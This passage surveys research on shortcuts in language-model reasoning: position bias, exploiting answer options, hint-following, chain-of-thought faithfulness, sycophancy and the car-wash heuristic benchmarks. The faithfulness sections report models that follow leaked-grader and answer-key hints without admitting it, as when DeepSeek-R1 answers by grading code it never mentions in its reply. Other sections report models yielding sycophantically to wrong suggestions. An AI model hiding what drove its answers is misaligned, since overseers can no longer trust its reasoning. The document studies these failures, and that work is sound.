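The spread narrowed in six of the eight models. The researchers then turned on the thinking mode of the two DeepSeek models. V3.2 became more even across positions, while V4 had little room to improve because it was already very even. They conclude that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias", which is a strong claim to base on two models from one company. The bias can also be larger in another language. GPT-5.2's step-by-step spread was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

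These findings are compatible with Wang's. Li and colleagues compared thinking with not thinking, averaged over every question, while Wang compared long chains of thought with short ones. Thinking may well reduce position bias overall, because the model solves more questions, but leave it in place when even a long chain of thought doesn't settle the answer. DeepSeek-R1's two scores, 0.019 and 0.071, are consistent with this.

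Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test with the answer options shuffled. On 1,037 questions from ten older tests, shuffling changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.8 points. Two small models' answers changed between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, in almost equal numbers each way. For DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. Ku takes this symmetry as a sign of randomness rather than position bias.

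The symmetry can't distinguish between them, because a random shuffle moves the right answer into a favoured position about as often as out of one. A model biased towards option A would therefore also gain about as many questions as it lost. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the position of the right answer.

Ku's better evidence is that the letters the models chose didn't differ significantly from an even distribution. With this many questions and five options, that test would start to detect a preference when one letter's share reached about 24% instead of 20%, so a large overall bias is unlikely. Randomness also explains much of the switching, because in five runs with the options in the same order, the 7B model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions.

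That 7B model appears to be Wang's R1-Qwen-7B, so the two studies seem to report conflicting results for the same model. But Ku used a different exam and didn't separate long chains of thought from short ones, so the study could have missed a bias confined to the longest ones. Ku's results for the leading models are even less informative, because five of those models scored above 97%, and Tamba found position bias impossible to detect at scores that high.

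### Judgements and preferences

Exam questions have right answers, so a model can solve them by thinking instead of guessing. Position bias lasts longer in tasks where there is less to solve.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with existing preference labels. They report that reasoning models favour the response that comes last. The effect was clear in DeepSeek-R1 but larger in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training. This table shows how often each model chose the response labelled as preferred on four datasets.

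| Dataset | V3, preferred first | V3, preferred last | R1, preferred first | R1, preferred last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

On Emerton-DPO, position made a difference of 54 points for V3 and 25 for R1. Reasoning training therefore can't be the main source of the position preference in this pair. The researchers suggest that the two models share it because they share training data. The results for their other pair were less consistent, as Llama 3.3 favoured the first response on Emerton-DPO, while a reasoning model distilled from it favoured the last.

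The researchers suspected that models treat earlier text as the reasoning and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, and DeepSeek models chose the later one more often.

The same models behaved differently on factual questions with ten options. In chemistry, R1 was right 92% of the time when the correct answer came first and 91% when it came last. V3 scored 57% and 37%, so it now favoured the first position. A model's position preference evidently can change from task to task.

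*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied choices involving risk and found that writing out the reasoning made position bias worse. It estimated a coefficient for position, where zero means no bias, in four models of eight or nine billion parameters. With a chain of thought, the coefficient rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preference switched to the other position.

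Part of the increase may arise because such models of choice usually measure a preference relative to the randomness in the choices. Writing out the reasoning generally made the language models' choices less random, which could enlarge the coefficient even if position mattered no more than before. This can't explain the reversal in Qwen 3, though. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may introduce a new dependence on order, or may just rationalise a preference that was already there.

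Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different tasks. In an exam, thinking reduces the number of unsolved questions, so the overall bias falls. A choice between a safe and a risky payment has no correct answer for the model to work out, and if the options are close, their order can decide which one it picks. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things: an average over a whole exam, a score for the longest chains of thought, and a coefficient from a choice model.

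### Using the content of the options

Position is a poor guide to the answer, but the content of the options can be a good one. A model can work backwards by trying each option in the problem to see which fits. It can also rule out options it can identify as false, or look for a pattern, such as an odd one out.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from the options. They tested 27 models, 11 of them reasoning models, on questions from 15 benchmarks in mathematics, science, economics and other subjects. Some prompts gave the question with its options and others asked for a free-text answer. Their measure, which they call exploitation, is

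E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. The formula compares the model's multiple-choice score with what it would get by solving the same questions as in free text and guessing the rest. With four options, a model that gets 60% in free text should get 70% with the options. If it gets 90%, then E is 20 points.

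Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained more than others. But a high free-text score limits how large E can be. OpenAI's o3 got 77% in free text, so its E on four-option questions could be at most 17 points, however well it used the options.

Some of the gain has an innocent explanation. A model may make a small slip, arrive at 107 dollars for the coat and choose 108 because it is the closest price. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them. Marking errors may explain some more of the gain. The researchers excluded questions whose answers their program couldn't grade, but the program marked free text by matching it to a known answer, so it could still reject a correct answer that was worded differently.

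To test how much models' scores depended on the right answer being in the list, the study replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option is correct. This statement was the right answer in one out of every k questions, where k is the number of options. When models first reasoned without the options, then saw them and reasoned again, the change lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points. This drop suggests that the models had been using the list to revise their answers.

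Making the wrong options harder to rule out had a limited effect. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and most models gained less from seeing its options. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. Having a model reason before it saw the options and then choose one immediately worked better, and kept multiple-choice scores close to ability in free text. This is difficult with reasoning models because most can't be stopped from thinking again once the options appear.

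The ICML 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. In the coat problem, a model that picks 120 may have stopped after the first discount, as the answer suggests, or it may have made some other error and picked 120 because it was the listed price closest to its result.

A list of plausible answers can apparently keep a model from solving a problem it could solve without the list. In a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, reasoning models did better after the researchers removed the options. When the options were there, the models may have been matching them to the story instead of keeping track of who knew what.

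### Answering without the question

A choices-only test shows a model the options but hides the question. A score above chance must then come from the options, or from memory if the model saw the item in training. Raman and colleagues found that their weakest reasoning model did better on this test than their strongest non-reasoning model. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above guessing. When they replaced one option with "none of the other options is correct", the reasoning models' average lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose this option 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the item as a trick.

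In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the answer choices. The models could achieve most of their choices-only accuracy without reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the whole question, but in only 15 when they saw the choices alone. Raising GPT-5 Mini's effort setting from low to high lengthened its reasoning but barely improved its choices-only score.

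This seems to conflict with the large lead that Raman and colleagues found for reasoning models, but they compared different models, while Balepur and colleagues tested each model with and without written reasoning. Reasoning models may do well without the question mainly because of knowledge or skills from their training, rather than because they write more before answering. The two studies also used mostly different models, which could account for some of the difference.

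Balepur and colleagues then read 180 choices-only chains of thought from three models on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as one that picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to guess the missing question. Shallow cues were more common when the answer was wrong.

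When models guessed the question, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly. The coat prices show how a model could infer the question, since two of them give 108 after a round discount. No guess used the original's exact wording, but the researchers couldn't rule out that models remembered some questions from training. The written reasoning may also leave out what determined an answer. It passed three standard checks, including whether it mentioned cues the researchers had planted, but they still treat it as soft evidence.

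One of their examples shows a shallow pattern failing. The hidden question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but its reason was that the engine was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

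### When using the options is legitimate

A useful test is whether the method would still work with different wrong options. Suppose the question is which number satisfies x³ − 4x = 15, and 3 is in the list. Substituting 3 gives 27 − 12 = 15, which proves that 3 is a solution regardless of the other options. A model that answers this way has done real mathematics, although it only had to check a solution, which is often easier than finding one.

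Elimination depends more on the answer list. If a model knows that one of four options must be true and that three are false, it can conclude that the fourth is true. This is valid reasoning from real knowledge, and students with partial knowledge do the same, but it can lead to a right answer that the model couldn't have produced without the options or explained. Adding a "none of the above" option tests for this, because ruling out the other answers no longer shows that the remaining one is right.

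The kitchen pattern fails the test completely, because it depended on how someone had written the wrong options and stopped working when one option changed. Relying on it is lazy reasoning, even when the model writes several paragraphs about kitchens. Balepur and colleagues suggest fixing such questions by making all the options similar in content, as guidelines for human exams already advise.

Guessing the hidden question is harder to classify because it takes knowledge and skill, sometimes more than the original question did. A high choices-only score therefore doesn't prove that a model is shallow or that a benchmark is worthless. It also doesn't prove that the model used the same method when it could see the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it, so they can't have been relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, three of the 12 models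 did about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their scores there could come largely from the options. The gap between the two scores grew noticeably when those models reasoned before answering.

Whether a model should get credit for using the options also depends on what the score is for. If the model's job is to choose from a fixed list that is sure to contain the right answer, using the list is part of the job. But most requests have no such list. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. For the rest, the free-text score is the better guide to what a user will get.

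## Hints that point to an answer

A hint is a cue that suggests a particular option, like the professor's opinion in the coat problem. Researchers can use hints to test a model's faithfulness, the degree to which its chain of thought states what determined the answer. If a hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some of their prompts began with worked examples in which the right answer was always A, and others suggested an answer. Both cues swayed models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

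Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

### How the test works

The experimenter first asks the coat question without a hint. Suppose the model correctly answers C, 108 dollars. The experimenter then asks again with a hint that points to another option, say A, and notes whether the model switches to A.

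As with reordered options, some of these switches would have happened without the hint. Switches to options that weren't hinted at show how common this is. In an invented example, a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, the second time with a hint. It switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two other options on 10. Those 10 switches average five per option, so chance accounts for about five of the 30 switches to the hinted option and the hint for about 25.

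Finally, a judge, usually another language model, reads the chains of thought behind the 30 switches and decides which ones mention using the hint. If ten do, the raw admission rate is 33%. Leaving out the five switches attributed to chance and dividing by 25 gives 40%, which is fairer because those five involved no use of the hint to mention.

Chen and colleagues used a correction of this kind, which assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options. That assumption is poor when the hint is correct, because experimenters can use a correct hint only on a question the model first got wrong, and the model may solve it on a second attempt without relying on the hint. When researchers asked such questions again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

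This table shows the main kinds of hint, if they point to option A.

| Hint | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | "I think the answer is (A)", then a request for the model's view |
| Visual mark | A black square beside the right option in ten worked examples, then beside A in the real question |
| Metadata | A block of tags describing the question, one of which lists A as the answer |
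| Leaked grader | A few lines of code, apparently from the program that marks the test, that accept only A |

Chen and colleagues also used a made-up earlier reply in which the model had chosen A, and a note telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

### Whether newer models still follow hints

Anthropic had come to believe that this test no longer worked on its models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model, it wrote that the model used such clues much less than earlier models had, and "in some settings essentially not at all". It has also said that its best faithfulness tests are unworkable on recent models because they depend on bad behaviour it no longer regularly sees.

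In July 2026, researchers repeated the test on ten Claude models and twenty others, and all thirty still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones that Chen and colleagues had tested, but still far too often to be described as "essentially not at all". Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed wrong hints the most. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models followed them at least as often as the Claude models did, so newer models are not reliably better at ignoring hints.

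An average over the six hints hides large differences between them. For Sonnet 4.5, the leaked grader changed far more answers than any other wrong hint, and the visual mark changed the answer on 24% of eligible questions. The user's opinion had almost no effect, so someone who tested only opinions would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 ignores hints.

Almost every model followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on MMLU. The formula for the cue-driven share predicts this, because a harder exam has more questions that a model can't answer on its own. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that a model is more likely to follow a hint on GPQA when it can't answer a question.

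Models also followed right hints more often than wrong ones. They may be able to tell good hints from bad, but at least part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Right hints appeared only on questions the model had missed, while wrong hints appeared on nearly all questions, including many the model could solve. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only wrong hints and found that models gave in more often when their original answer had been wrong. When answering directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's suggestion on 25% of the questions it had originally got wrong, compared with 8% of those it had got right.

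### Admitting right and wrong hints

All thirty models admitted using wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the judge's definition of an admission, which required the chain of thought to both mention the hint and depend on it. A right hint may lead a model to a valid solution that no longer depends on the hint. When the researchers counted any mention, the gap fell to about 21 points. In a separate check that left out questions the model sometimes solved without a hint, the gap was 19 points.

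Cornish and Rogers had found a larger difference in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. Testing only with wrong hints may therefore overestimate how often a model would mention a hint that helped it.

GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed, but the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed many. These rates are uncertain because OpenAI and Google reveal only a summary of the reasoning, as Anthropic does for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. A summary can leave out a hint that the full text mentions, so these models can't be fairly compared with ones whose full reasoning is visible. But the judge saw only summaries for GPT-5 too, so they can't explain the drop unless OpenAI changed how it writes them.

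### DeepSeek-R1 and the choice of judge

The July researchers couldn't reproduce the earlier results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it acknowledged them far more often. They wondered whether the company running the model was responsible, but results from a second provider agreed within the margin of error. They couldn't explain why R1 followed fewer hints.

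At least part of the difference in admissions comes from the choice of judge. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, found far fewer admissions than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same chains of thought, and its figure was close to the original 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, also got two different admission rates from one set of R1's answers. The rate was 74.8% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 94.8% when a program searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three judge models. Young's hints were also more explicit than the original ones, which may have made R1 more likely to mention them.

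One of R1's answers in the July test shows how judges can disagree. The question was about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. Leaked grading code accepted only option B, which was to seek a court order to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 kept returning to the code but chose option C, that doctors should respect her refusal. In its reply, it then argued for the court order and answered B, without mentioning the code.

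Opus 4.8 counted this as an admission, because R1 had discussed the code and then given the answer the code pointed to. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued in its reasoning against relying on the code. Opus 4.8's reading seems better, since R1 had written at one point that it would go with B because of the code. But a reader who saw only the reply would not have known that the code played any part.

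### Twelve open models

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with every hint pointing to a wrong answer. Each kind of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. The table shows how many answers switched to the hinted option, not corrected for chance, and how often the chain of thought admitted it, as judged by Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Switches | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
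| Leaked grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |

Young suggests that models discuss the top two hints more readily because those hints look like cheating, which safety training may have taught models to flag. Deferring to an expert or to one's own earlier answer does not look like cheating. A sixth hint, which only moved the target to option A, caused just 186 switches.

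The ranking of hints by number of switches depends heavily on their wording. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), the model's supposed earlier answer was the most effective hint and metadata the least. There the model had to explain an answer already written into the conversation, whereas Young's prompt only claimed that the model had chosen that answer before. The subject also matters, since hints swayed models less on algebra problems than on common-sense questions.

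Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Keyword matches are weak evidence for this, because they also count sentences that reject the hint. An answer normally gives reasons for the chosen option and leaves out much of what the model considered, so the gap needn't involve concealment. Still, anyone who reads only the answers will miss most mentions of the hint.

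Models with longer chains of thought did not consistently admit more of the hints they followed. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest chains of thought, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and admitted 56.9% of the hints it followed. GPT-OSS-120B admitted 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens. But these models differ in much more than length, so this comparison can't show how longer thinking would affect any one model. Chen and colleagues had found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that admitted it.

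A high admission rate can also mislead if the model follows many hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the unverbalised adoption rate, which is the rate of following a cue multiplied by the share of those cases in which the chain of thought doesn't admit it. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B admitted 68.3% of the hints it followed and Seed-1.6-Flash admitted 39.7%. But Qwen followed hints about twice as often (44.6% against 22.4%), so both models followed a hint without admitting it in roughly 14% of runs.

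Gema and colleagues planted users' preferences, such as political views, instead of answers. All 15 models they tested were less likely to mention that they were tailoring the answer when the preference appeared in a tool's output, such as the results of an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so they may overestimate how often an AI agent would mention a cue it came across while working.

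### When the chain of thought leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. No text could list everything that influenced an answer, so the omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They had small models answer each hinted question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, this chance was close to 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or a visual mark.

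However, a model that rarely mentions the hint can still do so at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of the 16 would do so 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention a professor's opinion, but at that rate most single chains of thought would leave it out. Testing whether an incomplete chain of thought can still produce the answer requires experiments that change its text.

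### Laziness or reasonable use of evidence

Following a hint isn't always lazy. A model that can't solve a problem may do well to take a professor's advice, since the professor probably knows more than someone who is guessing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the decision to follow a hint should depend on the model's own confidence.

Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options about 3.3% of the time. In the coat problem, it recommends A. A model that has done the arithmetic might give C 97% and each other option 1%. After the hint, C is still more than three times as likely as A, because 0.97 × 0.033 is about 0.032 and 0.01 × 0.9 is 0.009. A model that can't do the problem might give C 40% and each other option 20%. After the hint, it should consider A more than 13 times as likely as C, so it should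 switch, even though A is wrong. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same principle to measure how far sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, leads a model away from Bayesian updating.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer was right. They gave four leading models claims supporting wrong options on questions the models had answered correctly. The models followed a claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

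The models also followed the user's mistaken belief about as often when told that only a grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that they were just trying to please the user. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so they weren't responding only to the strength of the evidence.

A model can also go wrong by ignoring hints. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus would score better on a test of sycophancy. But when a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though half of the suggestions were correct. Opus seems to have resisted suggestions in general rather than distinguished strong evidence from weak.

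A leaked answer key is almost certainly right, but using it is still a shortcut, because a person who asks a model to solve a problem usually wants it to do the work. Copying the key is lazy reasoning if the model could have worked out the answer and the task called for that. If it couldn't have, relying on a credible source and saying so may be the best it can do.

A test can tell these cases apart only if it establishes what the model can do before it sees the hint. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over three turns. With reasoning turned off, the models gave in 3.5% of the time on hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on hard puzzles they almost never solved. Most of the times they gave in, therefore, they were deferring to the user because they had no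 answer of their own.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured a model's uncertainty by asking it each question 50 or 100 times. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 gave in to a user's new suggestion 5.5% of the time when its answers had all agreed, and 21.9% of the time when they had varied. They call giving in when the answers had all agreed "pure sycophancy". However, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and changing it might then be reasonable if the suggestion came from a good enough source.

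A better test would combine these designs by measuring accuracy and consistency without a hint, then adding right and wrong hints to the same questions and varying the source's stated accuracy. On a four-option question, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. If a model that can solve the question copies such a source, it is using a shortcut rather than weighing the evidence.

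### Hints and thinking budgets

None of these hint studies tested the same model with several thinking budgets on questions with right answers. Zaman and Srivastava's "larger inference-time budgets" allowed more attempts at each question but no extra room to think in each one. So we don't know how much thinking it takes for a model to stop following a hint, or whether more thinking would make it more likely to admit using one.

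Feng and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models. On questions with right answers, reasoning made five of the models less likely to follow a hint but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to. On questions Claude had originally answered correctly, it adopted the user's suggestion 8% of the time when answering directly and 17% of the time when reasoning.

Yang and colleagues tested whether two models gave in to a user's pressure over several turns, with reasoning off and at maximum. On the hard puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in 19.2% of the time with reasoning off and GPT-5.6 Luna 12.5%, and neither gave in at maximum. Claude's drop is partly due to missing data, because it ran out of tokens on some of the largest puzzles and the researchers excluded those replies. In the conversations they could compare at both settings, its rate fell by only 7.8 points.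 Both models also solved nearly all the puzzles they completed at maximum reasoning, so they had much less need of the user's answer. A single hint in the prompt may work differently from repeated pressure.

Gema and colleagues varied the effort setting, but used preferences instead of answers as hints. Higher effort made the GPT-OSS models more likely to state that they were tailoring their answer to the preference, wherever it appeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, two much larger models, didn't improve as consistently. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reasoning length was only weakly related to whether a model followed a user's wrong answer, and the direction of the relationship varied.

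An experiment on hints and thinking budgets would also have to record how many thinking tokens the model actually used. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 thinking tokens whether its limit was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. A hint study that relied on those limits would have compared three nearly identical amounts of thinking.

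## Surface features of the problem that stand in for working it out

A problem can mislead a model even when nobody has suggested an answer. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk. He had to drive, because the car needed to be at the car wash.

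The cue here is the short distance, and the shortcut is "walk if it's close". That rule works for most errands, but this one has an unstated condition. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

### How distance decides the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect of distance in seven open models. They placed the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The models had to answer directly, and the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

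s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that the model is more likely than not to choose walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8, equivalent to odds between nine to one and about a million to one in favour of walking.

A model that took account of the car should prefer driving at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop. The goal of washing a car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. So the goal influenced the answer, but in six models it didn't outweigh a short distance. Those models switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and three kilometres away.

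The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, where its score was 0.9. The car-wash goal lowered its scores by about 2.5, which takes 0.9 down to roughly −1.6. If it had preferred walking more strongly, the same reduction would have left it with the wrong answer.

The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-120B was affected by the same two influences as the other models. The shape of its curve doesn't prove this, because a long distance is a second reason to drive, so even a model that understood the problem might become more confident as the distance grew. The evidence from the other six models is stronger, since no reading of the question makes driving right at three kilometres and wrong at 100 metres.

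### A right answer can come from caution

The same team had published a wider test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, in March 2026. Each of its scenarios pairs a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a condition that the prompt doesn't state. For example, a petrol station sounds like the right place to take a car with a flat tyre, but it may not repair tyres. The team ran 14 models ten times on each of 500 prompts.

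The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 74.6% of the prompts right on all ten tries. A small hint raised the models' average accuracy from 59.2% to 74.5%. In the car-wash scenario, the hint was little more than the words "at the car wash" added to the request. The improvement suggested that the models already had the necessary knowledge of the condition and only needed a hint to use it.

The team also rewrote the scenarios so that the condition no longer applied. In one, the person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is fine. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these versions, and the average share of prompts with ten correct answers fell from 69% to 51%.

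This control matters because a model that answers "drive" whenever it is in doubt would get the original question right. The gift-card version distinguishes that habit from an inference about the car.

| How the model answers | Washing the car | Buying a gift card |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the trip needs the car | Drive | Walk |
| Always takes the cautious option | Drive | Drive |
| Goes by the distance | Walk | Walk |

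The first two models would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the first one. But the second model skips the same step as the model that goes by the distance, so it is also using a shortcut, though a less obvious one.

Li and colleagues revised the paper in September and withdrew much of their earlier interpretation. The 75% figure mixes questions where the condition applies with questions where it doesn't, so it doesn't measure how well models resist the cue. On only the questions where the condition applies, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.5% correctly on all ten tries. The versions with hints had sometimes changed the question too, which makes the 15-point gain hard to interpret. Only 4 of the 100 pairs of original and rewritten scenarios that the team checked were close enough in wording and length for a fair comparison.

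One of the corrections strengthens the case that cues matter. The March analysis found no consistent relationship between cue strength and accuracy. But when the team compared only the 19 scenarios that had strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, average accuracy was 70% with the strong cues, 76% with the medium ones and 84% with the weak ones, as expected from the results for distance.

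### Changing one fact at a time

The September paper replaced the faulty pairs with 100 new ones, called CORE-100, whose two versions differ by a very small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", so the person can now carry the item. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed the answer. They then asked ten models each two-option question seven times and used a program to read the choices.

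Their measure, selectivity, is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the condition applies, minus the rate when it doesn't. A model that always drives or always walks scores zero. The table gives both rates for seven of the models. The last column covers only the 16 car-wash-type scenarios, in which some object has to be at the destination.

| Model | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Cautious when it applies, car-wash type only |
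|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

All ten models wrongly chose the cautious option more often than they missed a condition that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it ranked fourth in selectivity because it also chose the cautious option when no condition applied. The human judges chose the cautious option 96% of the time when it was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the judges, although the comparison favours them because their judgements decided which pairs stayed in the test.

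The models were excessively cautious about equally often for every type of condition, but the conditions they missed were mostly of the car-wash type. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested got at least 96% of these scenarios right, two of them without error, so the results only partly support their claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. The question is well known, and models trained after February 2026 could have learned the answer from discussions of it, which may explain some of that success. The new pairs reduce this risk, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" would get the other half of each pair wrong.

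Prompts that are supposed to help also look less useful when tested on the pairs. The researchers told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into parts. Thinking step by step changed selectivity by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a 4-point gain for DeepSeek R1 from breaking the goal into parts. Listing the conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score on the March benchmark by 9 points, but on the new pairs it made the model more cautious when it shouldn't have been and lowered its selectivity by 4 points.

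We can learn little about thinking itself from the step-by-step result, because the models ran with their default reasoning settings. A model like R1 was already writing a long chain of thought without being told to.

### Knowing the condition without using it

Models that recommend walking to the car wash surely have the information that washing a car requires a car. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to detect that a request can't work, or detect it and proceed anyway. They wrote 1,145 of these requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to encourage a calculation.

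Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. In another 13.5%, it recognised the problem but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of requests and recognised the problem but complied in another 44.0%. Models avoided fewer traps when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. They could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers later asked about it without the surrounding task.

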